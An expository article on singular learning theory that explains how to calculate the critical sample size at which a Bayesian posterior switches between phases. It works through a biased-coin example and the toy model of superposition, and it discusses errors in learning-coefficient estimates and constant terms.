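# Critical sample sizes in Bayesian learning: when and how the posterior switches from one phase to another

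## What a phase is and why the posterior can switch between phases

Bayesian learning fits a statistical model by keeping a probability distribution over the model's parameters rather than a single best estimate. The prior is that distribution before any data, and the posterior is the distribution after n data points. In classical models, the posterior narrows around one point as data accumulate, which Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, likens to a gradual increase of confidence. In models with layers or hidden variables, such as neural networks, most of the posterior's mass may instead lie in one region of parameter space up to a certain sample size and in a different region soon after it.

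Such a region is a phase, and the sample size at which the posterior switches from one phase to another is a critical sample size. These terms come from physics, where water turns to steam at a particular temperature; here the number of data points corresponds to the temperature. Singular learning theory predicts these switches. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe began developing it at the end of the twentieth century, using tools from algebraic geometry.

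### Posterior, loss and free energy

Let p(x|w) be the probability that the model with parameter w gives to a data point x. The loss L(w) is the expected value of −log p(x|w) for a new point from the true source, and L_n(w) is the average of the same quantity over the n points in hand. Logarithms are natural throughout, so losses come in nats. Multiplying the n probabilities together gives exp(−n·L_n(w)), the likelihood. The posterior density at w is the likelihood times the prior density φ(w), divided by a constant that makes the total equal to one:

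Z_n = ∫ exp(−n·L_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

This constant is the marginal likelihood, which Levine (2026) describes in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, as the probability the model assigns to the sample before anyone has picked a parameter. The free energy is F_n = −log Z_n, so a low free energy means the model, including its prior, predicted the data well. A difference of one nat between two free energies corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1.

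### The learning coefficient

Loss alone does not settle how much posterior mass a region holds, because the mass is an integral and depends also on how much room there is near the best point. Take a best parameter w₀ and ask how much prior probability lies on nearby parameters whose loss exceeds L(w₀) by at most ε. Call this V(ε). As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks too, and under the conditions below it does so in a standard way:

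V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and the whole number m is its multiplicity. A small λ means near-optimal parameters stay plentiful even when the tolerance is strict.

Two of Levine's examples show what the exponent measures. If the excess loss is w² on the interval from −1 to 1, the parameters within ε of the best fill an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. With d parameters and a bowl-shaped loss, the same reasoning gives λ = d/2, and the model is called regular. If the excess loss is instead a²b² on a square of side 2 centred at the origin, it is zero along both axes, and the region within ε of zero has an area of order √ε · log(1/ε). So λ = 1/2 and m = 2, whereas a bowl in two parameters would give λ = 1. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 cuts the area inside a round bowl a²+b² by a factor of 100, but cuts the area for a²b² by a factor of only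 about 6, from 33% of the square to 5.6%.

Models with such degenerate optima are called singular. Neural networks are singular because many different parameter settings compute the same function. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, shows how to obtain λ in general. Hironaka's theorem guarantees a change of coordinates that turns the excess loss into a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁)·u₂^(2k₂)···. The prior, multiplied by the stretching factor of the new coordinates, becomes a product of the coordinates raised to powers h₁, h₂ and so on, times a positive function. Then λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and m is the largest number of coordinates that attain it together. The loss a²b² already has this form, with k₁ = k₂ = 1 and both h's zero, so both coordinates give 1/2, which means λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Because the rule includes the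 prior, λ depends on the prior as well as the model and the data source. A prior that vanishes at the singular points, such as Jeffreys' prior, raises λ to d/2 or more.

### Watanabe's free energy formula

The volume V(ε) leads almost directly to the free energy. After n data points, a parameter with excess loss ε has its weight multiplied by roughly exp(−nε), relative to the best parameter. Where ε is well below 1/n this changes little, and where ε is well above 1/n almost nothing remains. The marginal likelihood is therefore about exp(−n·L_n(w₀)) times V(1/n), the prior volume of the parameters that n data points cannot yet tell from the best. Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's formula:

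F_n = n·L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O(1).

The first term is the misfit of the best parameter. The second is a penalty for having to find that parameter within the prior, and in a regular model it equals ½ log n per parameter. The third is small (log log n is under 2 at n = 1,000), and practical calculations usually treat it as part of the constant. The last term stays bounded in probability as n grows. Watanabe's 2022 review gives it as a random quantity that depends on the sample and converges only in distribution.

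The proof needs several conditions, which *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) lists in full for data written in bits, such as coin tosses.

- The data points are independent draws from one source.
- The parameter set is closed and bounded, with a boundary that analytic inequalities describe.
- The log probability ratio between the truth and the model is analytic in w, meaning that a convergent power series represents it near every point. Networks with the common ReLU activation, which has a corner at zero, can violate this.
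- The prior density is smooth and positive, apart from an analytic factor.
- The model has relatively finite variance. If K(w) is the average of log p(x|w₀)/p(x|w), then the average of the square of that log ratio must be at most a constant times K(w).

The variance condition requires that any parameter with nearly the best loss also make nearly the same predictions as the best parameter, point by point. It holds whenever the model contains the true distribution, and generally in regular models. It can fail when a singular model does not contain the true distribution, for instance when two equally good phases make different predictions. The free energy then follows a different law.

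### One free energy for each region

Applied to the whole parameter space, the formula describes only the end of learning, when the region of lowest loss holds all the posterior probability. Deep networks may never reach that stage, since Watanabe considers even a huge data set far from infinite for such a model. To describe the earlier stages, we can split the integral into separate regions of parameter space.

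Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, cover the parameter space with finitely many regions. Each region α has in its interior a point w_α of lowest loss for that region. They then split the prior smoothly among the regions, so that the marginal likelihood becomes a sum with one integral per region. Minus the logarithm of one such integral is the local free energy F_α of that phase. If the conditions hold inside the region, so does Watanabe's formula, with that region's own loss and learning coefficient:

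F_α ≈ n·L_α + λ_α log n + c_α.

The constant c_α includes all terms that grow more slowly than log n, including the effect of the share of the prior that falls in the region. For regular models, Troiani and Murfet quote a bound in which the constant depends on the curvature of the loss at the best point and on the prior density there, with a lower density giving a larger constant. Writing L_α for L_n(w_α) is a further simplification, because in a single data set n·L_n differs from n·L by an amount of order √n.

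The phases' contributions add up to the whole marginal likelihood, so each phase's share of the posterior is exp(−F_α) divided by the sum of exp(−F) over all phases. The phase with the lowest free energy has the most posterior mass and is the dominant phase. This ranking follows directly from Bayes' rule, without a separate model selection step.

Now compare a simple phase α with a complex phase β that has lower loss and a higher learning coefficient. Let ΔL = L_α − L_β be the loss saved, Δλ = λ_β − λ_α the complexity added and Δc = c_β − c_α. (Chen and colleagues subtract the losses the other way round, so their ΔL is negative.) The gap between the two free energies is

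F_β − F_α ≈ −n·ΔL + Δλ·log n + Δc.

The simple phase has more posterior mass while the gap is positive. Each additional data point lowers the gap by a constant ΔL and raises it by about Δλ/n. While n is below Δλ/ΔL, the increase is larger, so new data strengthen the simple phase even though it is less accurate. Beyond that point the gap shrinks, and it eventually becomes negative whatever the constants, because the term linear in n outgrows the logarithm. The critical sample size n_cr is the n at which the gap is zero and the two phases have equal posterior mass. Finding it requires solving one equation in n.

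The switch from the simple phase to the complex one depends on the complex phase having lower loss. If the two phases fit equally well, no difference in loss offsets the λ log n term, and the phase with the smaller λ keeps gaining posterior mass as the sample grows. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. The posterior can still switch if the constants favour the complex phase at first, but it then moves from complex to simple.

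### A coin with two phases

As a simple example, suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6. The prior puts half its mass on the coin being exactly fair and spreads the other half evenly over all probabilities of heads from 0 to 1.

The fair phase is a single point. The prior mass near the best parameter stays at one half however small the tolerance ε is, so V(ε) does not shrink and λ = 0. The loss is log 2 = 0.6931 nats per toss. In the other phase, the best parameter is 0.6 and the loss is 0.6730 nats per toss, which is the entropy of the coin. Excess loss there grows with the square of the distance from 0.6, so λ = 1/2. (Strictly, the theorem requires excluding biases next to 0 and 1, because log probabilities are unbounded there.) Moving from the fair phase to the other phase lowers the loss by ΔL = 0.0201 and raises the complexity by Δλ = 1/2.

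The posterior can be calculated exactly in this case. A particular sequence of n tosses with k heads has probability 2^(−n) if the coin is fair, and k!(n−k)!/(n+1)! if its bias is unknown. Suppose that exactly 60% of the tosses are heads. The fair phase holds 65% of the posterior after 5 tosses and peaks at 72% after 25, and Δλ/ΔL is indeed about 25. By 1,000 tosses, the odds are more than twenty million to one in favour of the unknown bias. The false hypothesis became more probable over the first 25 tosses, even though the data were representative, because the unknown-bias hypothesis had spread its prior probability over many wrong biases.

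This example averages over two models, a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias, and statisticians have long compared models this way. The same algebra applies to two separate regions of a single model, because the marginal likelihood is still a sum of two integrals.

The toy model of superposition, the network that Chen and colleagues study, has phases of the second sort. It compresses six inputs into two hidden units and is trained to reconstruct them. Its parameters are six vectors in the plane, one per input, and six biases, which makes 18 numbers. Good solutions place the vectors at the corners of a regular polygon, a k-gon. In the 6-gon, the 18 numbers are fixed except for a rotation of the whole figure, which leaves 17 constrained directions and λ = 17/2 = 8.5. In the 5-gon, the network ignores one input, whose vector and bias can change without affecting the loss. That frees three more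 directions, so λ = 14/2 = 7. The 5-gon has a higher loss than the 6-gon (0.0687 against 0.0482) but a lower λ, just as the fair coin does compared with the unknown bias.

### Local and global switches

With more than two phases, the dominant phase can stay the same at a critical sample size. Chen and colleagues rank all phases by posterior mass at a given sample size n. A local transition happens when two phases swap places in the ranking, and a global transition happens when the swap is for first place. The idea of the posterior jumping between regions goes back to section 7.6 of Watanabe's 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. Chen and colleagues also build on section 9.4 of his 2018 book *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics*. Their own paper gives the explicit definition of a critical sample size for a pair of phases.

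The toy model has a local switch, in which two phases change places at their own critical sample size but hardly any posterior mass is involved. A variant of the 5-gon, in which the ignored input has a small positive bias fixed at 1/12, has a loss of 0.0618 and a learning coefficient λ of 8.5. Its loss is slightly lower, so it must eventually hold more posterior mass than the plain 5-gon. But the 6-gon has the same λ and a much lower loss, and on Chen and colleagues' values it already holds nearly all the mass by the time the two 5-gons change places.

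### Data points, not training steps

In all these formulas, n is the number of data points, not the number of training steps. The two are easy to confuse because networks also change suddenly during training. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), adjusts a single parameter setting in small, noisy steps that tend to lower the loss on a fixed data set. The posterior is a distribution over all parameter settings at once and has no training steps. Levine calls the theory exact for Bayesian learning but not directly applicable to SGD.

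In grokking, a network fits its training data early and begins to generalize only much later, even though the data set does not grow in between. Cullen and colleagues use learning coefficients only to determine which of two solutions the posterior favours. They leave the timing of the move between solutions to be explained by the optimizer's dynamics.

Jumps in SGD training may still be related to Bayesian switches. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, SGD stayed for a time near the same polygons that define the posterior's phases, and they propose that every jump in training has an underlying Bayesian switch between the same two phases. They don't claim that every Bayesian switch has a matching jump in training. Samples from the posterior show a switch from 5-gon to 6-gon, but they never saw SGD make it, perhaps because a region of high loss separates the two shapes. *Stagewise Reinforcement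 Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), which extends the theory to reinforcement learning, also describes the link between Bayesian switches and stages of SGD training as conjectural. Training for longer doesn't necessarily increase n. In one set of Chen and colleagues' runs, SGD passed over the same 1,000 examples 4,500 times, so n stayed at 1,000 throughout.

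## Calculating the critical sample size for two phases

Setting the free energy gap between a simple phase α and a complex phase β to zero gives the equation for the critical sample size:

n·ΔL = Δλ·log n + Δc.

Predicting a switch takes four steps:

1. Choose a region of parameter space for each phase and find the best point in it.
2. Find the loss and the learning coefficient of each phase.
3. Find the constant terms, or at least estimate how large their difference could be.
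4. Solve the equation for n.

The fourth step is exact. Most of the error comes from the learning coefficients and the constants.

### Finding the losses and learning coefficients

Chen and colleagues divide the parameter space of the toy model by the number of corners in the outline around the six vectors and the number of positive biases. Parameters with five corners and no positive biases make up the region of the 5-gon. The exact position of a boundary hardly matters if it is far from the best points, because little posterior mass lies near the boundary. But the posterior within each region must concentrate around the chosen point at the sample sizes of interest, or the formula will describe the wrong solution.

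The toy model has an exact formula for the loss. In the 5-gon, the ignored input contributes 1/18 = 0.0556 and the five represented inputs together contribute 0.0132, for a total of 0.0687. The 6-gon represents all six inputs, which interfere with each other more, and its loss is 0.0482. Most models have no such formula, so we have to estimate the losses on a large set of fresh data. Using the same data for both phases helps, because part of the sampling noise cancels when we subtract one loss from the other.

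The learning coefficient λ is half the number of constrained directions if the excess loss near the best points is a sum of squares, one for each such direction. We can check this condition with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The number of zero eigenvalues should equal the dimension of the set of best points. For the 5-gon whose ignored input has a positive bias (the 5⁺-gon), Chen and colleagues found 17 positive eigenvalues and one zero eigenvalue, which comes from rotating the figure, so λ = 17/2. For the loss a²b², the check fails at the origin, where both eigenvalues are zero but the best points form two lines rather than a plane.

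Counting also gives λ for a linear network that multiplies its input by two matrices, with d inputs, d outputs and a middle layer of width r. The matrices have 2dr entries. Inserting any invertible r×r matrix and its inverse between them leaves the product unchanged, so if the target has rank r, r² directions in parameter space don't affect the output. λ is half the number of remaining directions, ½r(2d − r). *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) estimated λ numerically and recovered this value.

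Finding the learning coefficient λ in harder cases takes algebra, and Watanabe's 2024 review lists several shortcuts. If the excess loss is a sum of two parts that share no parameters, λ is the sum of their learning coefficients. If it is a product of two such parts, λ is the smaller of the two coefficients. The review also lists models for which λ is known, including normal mixtures, matrix factorization, hidden Markov models and deep linear networks.

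For other networks we must estimate λ by sampling. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced the usual method. It flattens the posterior by dividing n·L_n(w) by log n, and adds a penalty that keeps the sampler near the chosen point w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = (average of n·L_n(w) over the samples − n·L_n(w*)) / log n.

Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested this method on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, and the estimates agreed well with the exact values. (A misprint in their formula divides by the inverse temperature 1/log n instead of multiplying by it.) But λ varies by several orders of magnitude across their networks, and good agreement over that range can hide absolute errors that matter here. A critical sample size depends on the difference between two learning coefficients, so an error of 1 can matter a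 great deal even if both are in the thousands.

The sampler can also leave the phase it is meant to measure. In the toy model, this sometimes produced negative estimates. Chen and colleagues responded by using smaller step sizes and discarding any run in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the starting point.

When the multiplicity is 2, the estimate of λ can be misleading even with a perfect sampler. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) points out that the estimate then approaches λ only logarithmically and depends on how tightly the penalty confines the sampler. For the loss a²b² on its square, where λ = 1/2, the estimate without a penalty or sampling noise would be 0.36 at n = 1,000 and only 0.42 at n = 1,000,000.

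### Solving the equation

Suppose first that the constants are equal. With Δc = 0, the equation becomes

n / log n = Δλ/ΔL.

Elliott and colleagues use this form for reinforcement learning, with regret (the reward an agent misses compared with the best policy) in place of loss. The left side increases with n above n = e (about 2.7), so any ratio Δλ/ΔL larger than e has exactly one solution in that range. The critical sample size grows somewhat faster than the ratio. A ratio of 10 gives n_cr = 36, 100 gives 647 and 1,000 gives 9,118.

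With a constant, the solution requires the Lambert function W. By definition, W(x) is a number y for which y·e^y = x. To bring the crossing equation into that form, write a for Δλ/ΔL, divide both sides by Δλ and take exponentials. Rearranging gives

(−n/a)·e^(−n/a) = −(1/a)·e^(−Δc/Δλ),

and so

n_cr = −(Δλ/ΔL) · W₋₁( −(ΔL/Δλ)·e^(−Δc/Δλ) ).

The subscript is needed because two values of y satisfy y·e^y = x when x lies between −1/e and 0. W₀ is the value above −1, and W₋₁ is the value below −1. Standard numerical libraries include both. One can also find n without the function by substituting a large guess into the right side of n = (Δλ·log n + Δc)/ΔL and repeating with the result until it stops changing.

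A solution does not always exist. The free energy gap F_β − F_α is largest at n = Δλ/ΔL, where it equals Δλ·(log(Δλ/ΔL) − 1) + Δc. If even this maximum is negative, the complex phase has more posterior mass at every n. Dividing by Δλ gives the condition for a crossing:

log(Δλ/ΔL) + Δc/Δλ ≥ 1.

When the inequality is strict, there are two crossings, one on each side of n = Δλ/ΔL. The complex phase overtakes the simple phase at the larger one, which is n_cr. At the smaller one, the simple phase would overtake the complex phase, but we should ignore this crossing because the formula does not hold there. As n approaches zero, λ log n goes to minus infinity, faster for the phase with the larger λ, so the formula always favors the complex phase at tiny n. The actual posterior at n = 0 is the prior. The smaller root is often less than one data point. If a strongly negative Δc moves it up into the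 tens, an early switch from complex to simple is conceivable, but checking for it requires the exact integrals.

### From the 5-gon to the 6-gon

For the switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, Chen and colleagues use ΔL = 0.02055, Δλ = 1.5 and Δc = 2.7535, so Δλ/ΔL is 73.0. Starting from a guess of n = 500, repeated substitution gives 587.6, 599.4, 600.8 and 601.0, so n_cr = 601. The smaller root is n = 0.16. In their posterior samples, the switch occurs between n = 600 and n = 700.

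Without the constant, the critical sample size would be 445. At n = 601, log n is 6.4, so the constant has the same effect as raising Δλ by 2.7535/6.4 = 0.43. A constant therefore usually matters less than the learning coefficients, but it is still too large to ignore.

Chen and colleagues make the same calculation for a switch from the 4⁺-gon to the 5-gon. The 4⁺-gon represents four inputs and gives one of the two ignored inputs a positive bias. With ΔL = 0.03543, Δλ = 2 and Δc = 1.6207, they find n_cr ≈ 380, compared with 327 when they leave out Δc.

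However, the losses must be in nats. The paper defines the model's probability density as proportional to exp(−½·‖x − f(x)‖²), where f(x) is the network's reconstruction of the input x, so the negative log likelihood is half the squared error. The tabulated losses are the whole squared error, so the figure of 601 applies to a posterior that also uses the whole squared error. Taken literally, the paper's definition gives a ΔL of 0.01028 and an n_cr of about 1,317. Halving ΔL more than doubles the critical sample size, so the factor in front of a squared error is worth checking first.

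### What goes into the constant

For a regular phase with d parameters and one best point w₀, we can write down most of the constant by approximating the integral near w₀ with a Gaussian:

c = −log φ(w₀) + ½·log det H − (d/2)·log 2π,

where φ is the prior density and H is the Hessian of the loss at w₀. A thin prior at the best point raises c, and so does sharp curvature, because fewer nearby parameters are then almost as good. A phase with free directions has the same ingredients, but 2λ replaces d, only the constrained directions count towards the curvature, and we integrate along the free directions instead of evaluating at one point.

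Three other things can enter:

- If the multiplicity m is above 1, c includes −(m−1)·log log n, which for m = 2 changes only from −1.74 to −1.96 as n goes from 300 to 1,200.
- If a region contains several equivalent copies of the best point, their contributions add up, which lowers c by the logarithm of the number of copies.
- The best parameter for a particular sample fits that sample better than w₀ does. This lowers the free energy by an amount that varies from sample to sample.

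Of these, Chen and colleagues included only the prior density at the best point. Their prior is a standard normal distribution for each of the 18 numbers, so the term that differs between phases is half the sum of their squares. This is 6.378 for the 6-gon, which has longer vectors and larger biases, and 3.624 for the 5-gon with the ignored input's vector and bias set to zero. The difference is the Δc of 2.7535. They say the constant terms are not well understood and that they assume the prior makes the leading contribution.

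That assumption is doubtful. The 6-gon has three more constrained directions, so the factor of 2π alone contributes −1.5·log 2π = −2.757 to Δc. This cancels the prior term almost exactly and would move n_cr from 601 back to about 445. The curvature and the volume along the 5-gon's free directions also change n_cr, by amounts that the prior term doesn't determine. Because 601 was calculated from only part of Δc, its last digit means little.

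The number of copies is easier to work out. Six inputs can go around a hexagon in 5! = 120 different orders, not counting rotations. For the 5-gon there are 6 choices of ignored input and 4! = 24 orders for the rest, which makes 144. The extra copies favour the 5-gon by log(144/120) = 0.18 nats and would raise n_cr from 601 to 611.

The choice of prior matters more. If the normal prior had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the prior term would fall to a quarter of its value and n_cr would be 485. With a standard deviation of ½, n_cr would be 1,043. Elliott and colleagues note more generally that changing the prior in the two regions can delay a switch or remove it altogether. They leave the constants out of their equation and treat whether this is reasonable as an empirical question.

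We can measure the whole constant by sampling, though this takes more computation. We multiply n·L_n(w) by an inverse temperature β, so that β = 0 gives the prior and β = 1 gives the posterior. As *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance* sets out, the derivative of the free energy with respect to inverse temperature is the average energy, here the average of n·L_n(w). So we can sample within one region at a series of values of β, integrate the averages from β = 0 to β = 1, and subtract the logarithm of the region's prior probability to get the region's full free energy, including every constant. WBIC, a method Watanabe describes, takes less computation because it uses only β = 1/log n. It gets the log n term right but doesn't determine the constant.

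### The coin, exactly

We can compare the formula with an exact answer using the coin from the previous section, which lands heads 60% of the time. The simple phase is the fair coin and the complex phase is the unknown bias, with Δλ = 1/2 and ΔL = 0.020136, so Δλ/ΔL is 24.8. With only these two terms, n_cr is about 119.

To calculate the critical sample size exactly, we start with the probability of a sequence with k heads in n tosses, which in the complex phase is B(k+1, n−k+1) = k!(n−k)!/(n+1)!, where B is the Beta function. Minus the logarithm of this probability is the phase's free energy for that sequence, and we average it over all the sequences that the coin might produce. The free energy of the fair phase is n·log 2 for every sequence. The two are equal at n = 71.8, so the complex phase has the higher average free energy after 71 tosses and the lower after 72. The two-term answer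 is too high by about 65%.

The missing constant, Δc = −0.705, has two parts. The prior density, the curvature and the factor of 2π in the Gaussian formula contribute −0.205. The other −0.5 arises because the complex phase can adjust its bias to fit the sample. A regular phase that contains the truth gains an average of half a nat per parameter this way. With this constant, the crossing equation gives 70.7 tosses, about one toss from the exact answer.

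The second part depends on the data. If a sample has exactly 60% heads, the bias that fits it best is the true one, so adjusting the bias gains nothing. The switch then comes at about 106 tosses rather than 72. A critical sample size therefore describes either averages or a typical sample, and it's necessary to say which.

The coin example also shows why we should ignore the smaller root of the crossing equation. By exact calculation, the two phases have equal posterior mass after one toss, and on average the fair phase has more from the second toss until the 71st. The smaller root, which appears near n = 5 when the constant is included, wrongly suggests that the complex phase has more posterior mass before then.

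### How errors change the answer

For small errors, the change in n_cr is approximately

(log n · error in Δλ + error in Δc − n · error in ΔL) / (ΔL − Δλ/n),

with n set to n_cr. For the 5-gon and 6-gon, the denominator is 0.018. An error of one nat in the constant therefore moves n_cr by about 55, and an error of 0.001 in ΔL moves it by about 33. An error of 0.5 in Δλ moves it by nearly 180. That is the effect of miscounting a single direction.

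Even exact mathematics can leave that much doubt. In the version of the toy model with five inputs, the posterior should switch from a 4-gon with a loss of 0.06667 to a 5-gon with a loss of 0.01583. The 5-gon has λ = 7. At the 4-gon, though, the loss is not twice differentiable, because vectors at right angles sit exactly where the ReLU activation has its corner. The curvature depends on the direction of approach, and Chen and colleagues list four possible values of λ. Using their constants (Δc = 1.624), the crossing equation gives:

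| λ of the 4-gon | Δλ | n_cr |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 383 |
| 4.5 | 2.5 | 315 |
| 5 | 2 | 249 |
| 5.5 | 1.5 | 186 |

The prediction varies by a factor of two. In the limit of large n, the directions with the smallest exponent should hold most of the volume near the 4-gon, which supports using λ = 4. At a few hundred data points, the other directions may still contribute. Chen and colleagues used sampling to estimate λ for the 4-gon in the six-input model and got 5.3, close to the top of the range.

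Estimating λ by sampling brings similar uncertainty. In the six-input model, the estimates were 7.7 for the 5-gon and 9.0 for the 6-gon, while the exact values are 7 and 8.5. Both estimates are too high, so much of the error cancels in the difference. The estimated Δλ is 1.32, which gives an n_cr of 539 instead of 601. But the estimates varied between sampling runs, with standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.59. If these errors are independent, Δλ from a single pair of runs has a standard deviation of about 1.0. Changing Δλ by that amount in either direction gives an n_cr from about 210 to 920. Averaging several runs narrows this range but doesn't remove any bias that the runs share.

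Mixing exact and estimated values of λ is risky for the same reason. The 4⁺-gon has an estimated λ of 5.76. Subtracting this from the 5-gon's exact λ of 7 gives Δλ = 1.24 and n_cr = 237. Subtracting it from the 5-gon's estimated λ of 7.7 gives Δλ = 1.94, close to the value of 2 that gives Chen and colleagues' figure of 380. Using two estimates at least allows shared errors to cancel.

### When there is no switch

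If one phase has lower loss, a lower learning coefficient and a lower constant, it has more posterior mass at every sample size. If it has lower loss and a lower learning coefficient but a higher constant, it may have less posterior mass at small sample sizes. Any such deficit shrinks as the sample grows, so there is at most one switch. In this second case Δλ is negative, and the Lambert formula requires the branch W₀ instead of W₋₁.

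When two phases have equal learning coefficients, the logarithmic term cancels and n_cr = Δc/ΔL. This is the case for the 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon. Here ΔL is 0.01361 and Chen and colleagues' prior terms give Δc = 2.750, so the 6-gon overtakes the 5⁺-gon at n = 202. If Δc were zero, the 6-gon would be ahead from the start.

If the losses are equal, the equation reduces to Δλ·log n = −Δc. The posterior then switches in the reverse direction, from complex to simple, at n = e^(−Δc/Δλ) if Δc is negative, and otherwise does not switch.

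Even a phase that fits the data perfectly may not dominate the posterior at small n. With four inputs, the 4-gon reconstructs everything and has zero loss. Chen and colleagues conclude that it must dominate the posterior at every n, but this is true only among the phases they compare. A network whose biases are so negative that it always outputs zero has a loss of 1/3, but small changes to its parameters don't change its output, so its λ is 0. With the same kind of prior term as before, Δc is 2. The crossing equation then puts the switch from this inactive network to the 4-gon at between 54 and 78 data points, depending on which λ we use for the 4-gon. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such high-loss phases may dominate at very small n, but leave them out of their experiments. The formula is unreliable at such small samples, so these figures show only that an earlier switch is possible.

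## Estimating how posterior mass divides near the critical point

The free energies that determine the critical sample size also give each phase's share of the posterior at all other sample sizes, which shows how gradual the switch is. But they describe an average sample, and the switch can happen at quite different sample sizes for different datasets from the same source.

### The share curve for an average sample

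The log odds of the complex phase β over the simple phase α are the free energy gap with its sign reversed:

log odds ≈ n·ΔL − Δλ·log n − Δc.

If no other phase holds much mass, β's share of the posterior is the logistic function of its log odds, 1/(1 + exp(−log odds)). Near the critical sample size, log n changes slowly, so the log odds rise almost linearly with n and the share follows an almost logistic curve.

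For the switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, with n_cr = 601, the two-phase formula gives the 6-gon 3% of the mass at n = 400, 14% at 500, 50% at 600, 86% at 700 and 97% at 800. Chen and colleagues draw their theoretical curves the same way, but sum over five phases. The other three phases hold only about 0.2% of the mass at n = 601, so the two-phase formula is accurate there.

A share of 10% corresponds to log odds of −log 9, and a share of 90% to +log 9. Each new data point adds about ΔL − Δλ/n_cr to the log odds. The transition window, in which the complex phase goes from 10% to 90%, therefore has a width of

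window ≈ 2·log 9 / (ΔL − Δλ/n_cr).

For the two polygons the denominator is 0.01805, so the window is 243 data points wide, or 40% of n_cr. Solving for the two ends without the straight-line approximation gives n = 477 and n = 721, which are 244 apart. An error in Δc shifts this curve sideways but hardly changes the width of the window.

Substituting the crossing equation gives the width relative to n_cr:

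window / n_cr ≈ 2·log 9 / (Δλ·(log n_cr − 1) + Δc).

With Δc = 0, the relative widths are:

| Δλ | n_cr = 1,000 | n_cr = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 23% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.3% |

Making the critical sample size n_cr a thousand times larger only halves the relative width of the transition window, because the width depends on n_cr through its logarithm. The width is also inversely proportional to Δλ. A switch that fixes only three more directions (Δλ = 1.5) is gradual at any ordinary sample size, although the literature describes the posterior as jumping.

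The coin that lands heads 60% of the time has Δλ = 1/2, and its switch is too gradual to have a full window. In samples with exactly 60% heads, the unknown-bias phase always has at least 28% of the posterior, and it reaches 90% only after about 235 tosses. In general, the simple phase never reaches 90% if the free energy gap peaks below log 9, or about 2.2 nats.

### How the sample shifts the switch

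In a particular sample, the evidence for the complex phase is not exactly n·ΔL. It is the sum over the n data points of the log likelihood ratio log p(x|w_β)/p(x|w_α), where w_α and w_β are the best points of the two phases. Each term has mean ΔL. Let σ² be its variance. The sum then has mean n·ΔL and standard deviation σ√n, and for large n it is roughly normal. So the probability that the complex phase has more posterior mass at sample size n is about

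Φ( (n·ΔL − Δλ·log n − Δc) / (σ√n) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

This also tells us how far the switch itself moves. Suppose that at n_cr the sum is one standard deviation too low. The complex phase then needs extra data to make up a shortfall of σ√n_cr nats, and it gains about ΔL − Δλ/n_cr per data point. The switch points of different samples therefore have a standard deviation of about

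spread ≈ σ√n_cr / (ΔL − Δλ/n_cr).

Estimating σ takes no extra computation. To estimate ΔL, we already compare the two phases' log likelihoods point by point on fresh data. The average difference estimates ΔL, and the standard deviation of the differences estimates σ. We can also use σ to work out how much fresh data we need. For the polygons, σ is 0.17, so estimating ΔL with a standard error of 0.001 takes about 29,000 points.

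For the coin, heads adds log(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 nats to the evidence for the biased phase and tails subtracts 0.223 nats, so σ = 0.199. At the average switch point of 71.8 tosses, the noise is 1.7 nats, the log odds rise by 0.0132 per toss, and the formula gives a spread of 128 tosses. A spread that large would put many of the switches before the first toss. The straight-line approximation fails over such a long range because the average log odds fall at first and begin to rise only after about 25 tosses.

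Here we can calculate exactly how many samples the switch takes. The unknown-bias phase has more posterior mass than the fair-coin phase whenever a fair coin would produce the observed number of heads in n flips with probability below 1/(n+1).

| Tosses | Samples in which the unknown bias has more mass |
|---|---|
| 20 | 26% |
| 72 | 38% |
| 106 | 51% |
| 200 | 74% |
| 300 | 89% |

At 72 tosses the two average free energies are equal, but only 38% of samples favour the unknown bias, because lopsided samples favour it very strongly and so raise its average support. Half of samples favour it at about 106 tosses, which is also when a sample with exactly 60% heads starts to favour it.

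For the polygons, we can calculate σ from the closed-form errors. Each example in the toy model has a single active input, with a strength drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. If the 5-gon does not represent that input, the example favours the 6-gon by 0.285 nats on average; otherwise it favours the 5-gon by 0.032 nats on average. Weighting these two differences by 1/6 and 5/6, with opposite signs, recovers ΔL = 0.0206. The variance comes almost entirely from the input that the 5-gon does not represent, and σ = 0.172.

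The noise at n = 601 is then 4.2 nats and the spread is 233 data points, or 39% of n_cr. The straight-line approximation works better here than for the coin. According to the normal formula, the 6-gon leads in 16% of data sets by n = 404 and in 84% by n = 876, so late switches fall somewhat further from n_cr than early ones.

The spread also depends on the noise the model assumes. If the negative log likelihood is half the squared error, which puts the switch at n = 1,317, σ and ΔL both halve. The spread is then about 340, only 26% of n_cr. Assuming less noise makes the switch happen earlier but vary more between data sets, relative to n_cr.

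### Averages over data sets

One polygon holds 90% of the posterior when the log odds in its favor are log 9, and the noise of 4.2 nats is nearly twice that. At n = 601, where the average log odds are zero, one of the two polygons therefore holds more than 90% of the posterior in about 60% of data sets. Each polygon's average share over data sets is near 50%, but few individual data sets divide the posterior that evenly.

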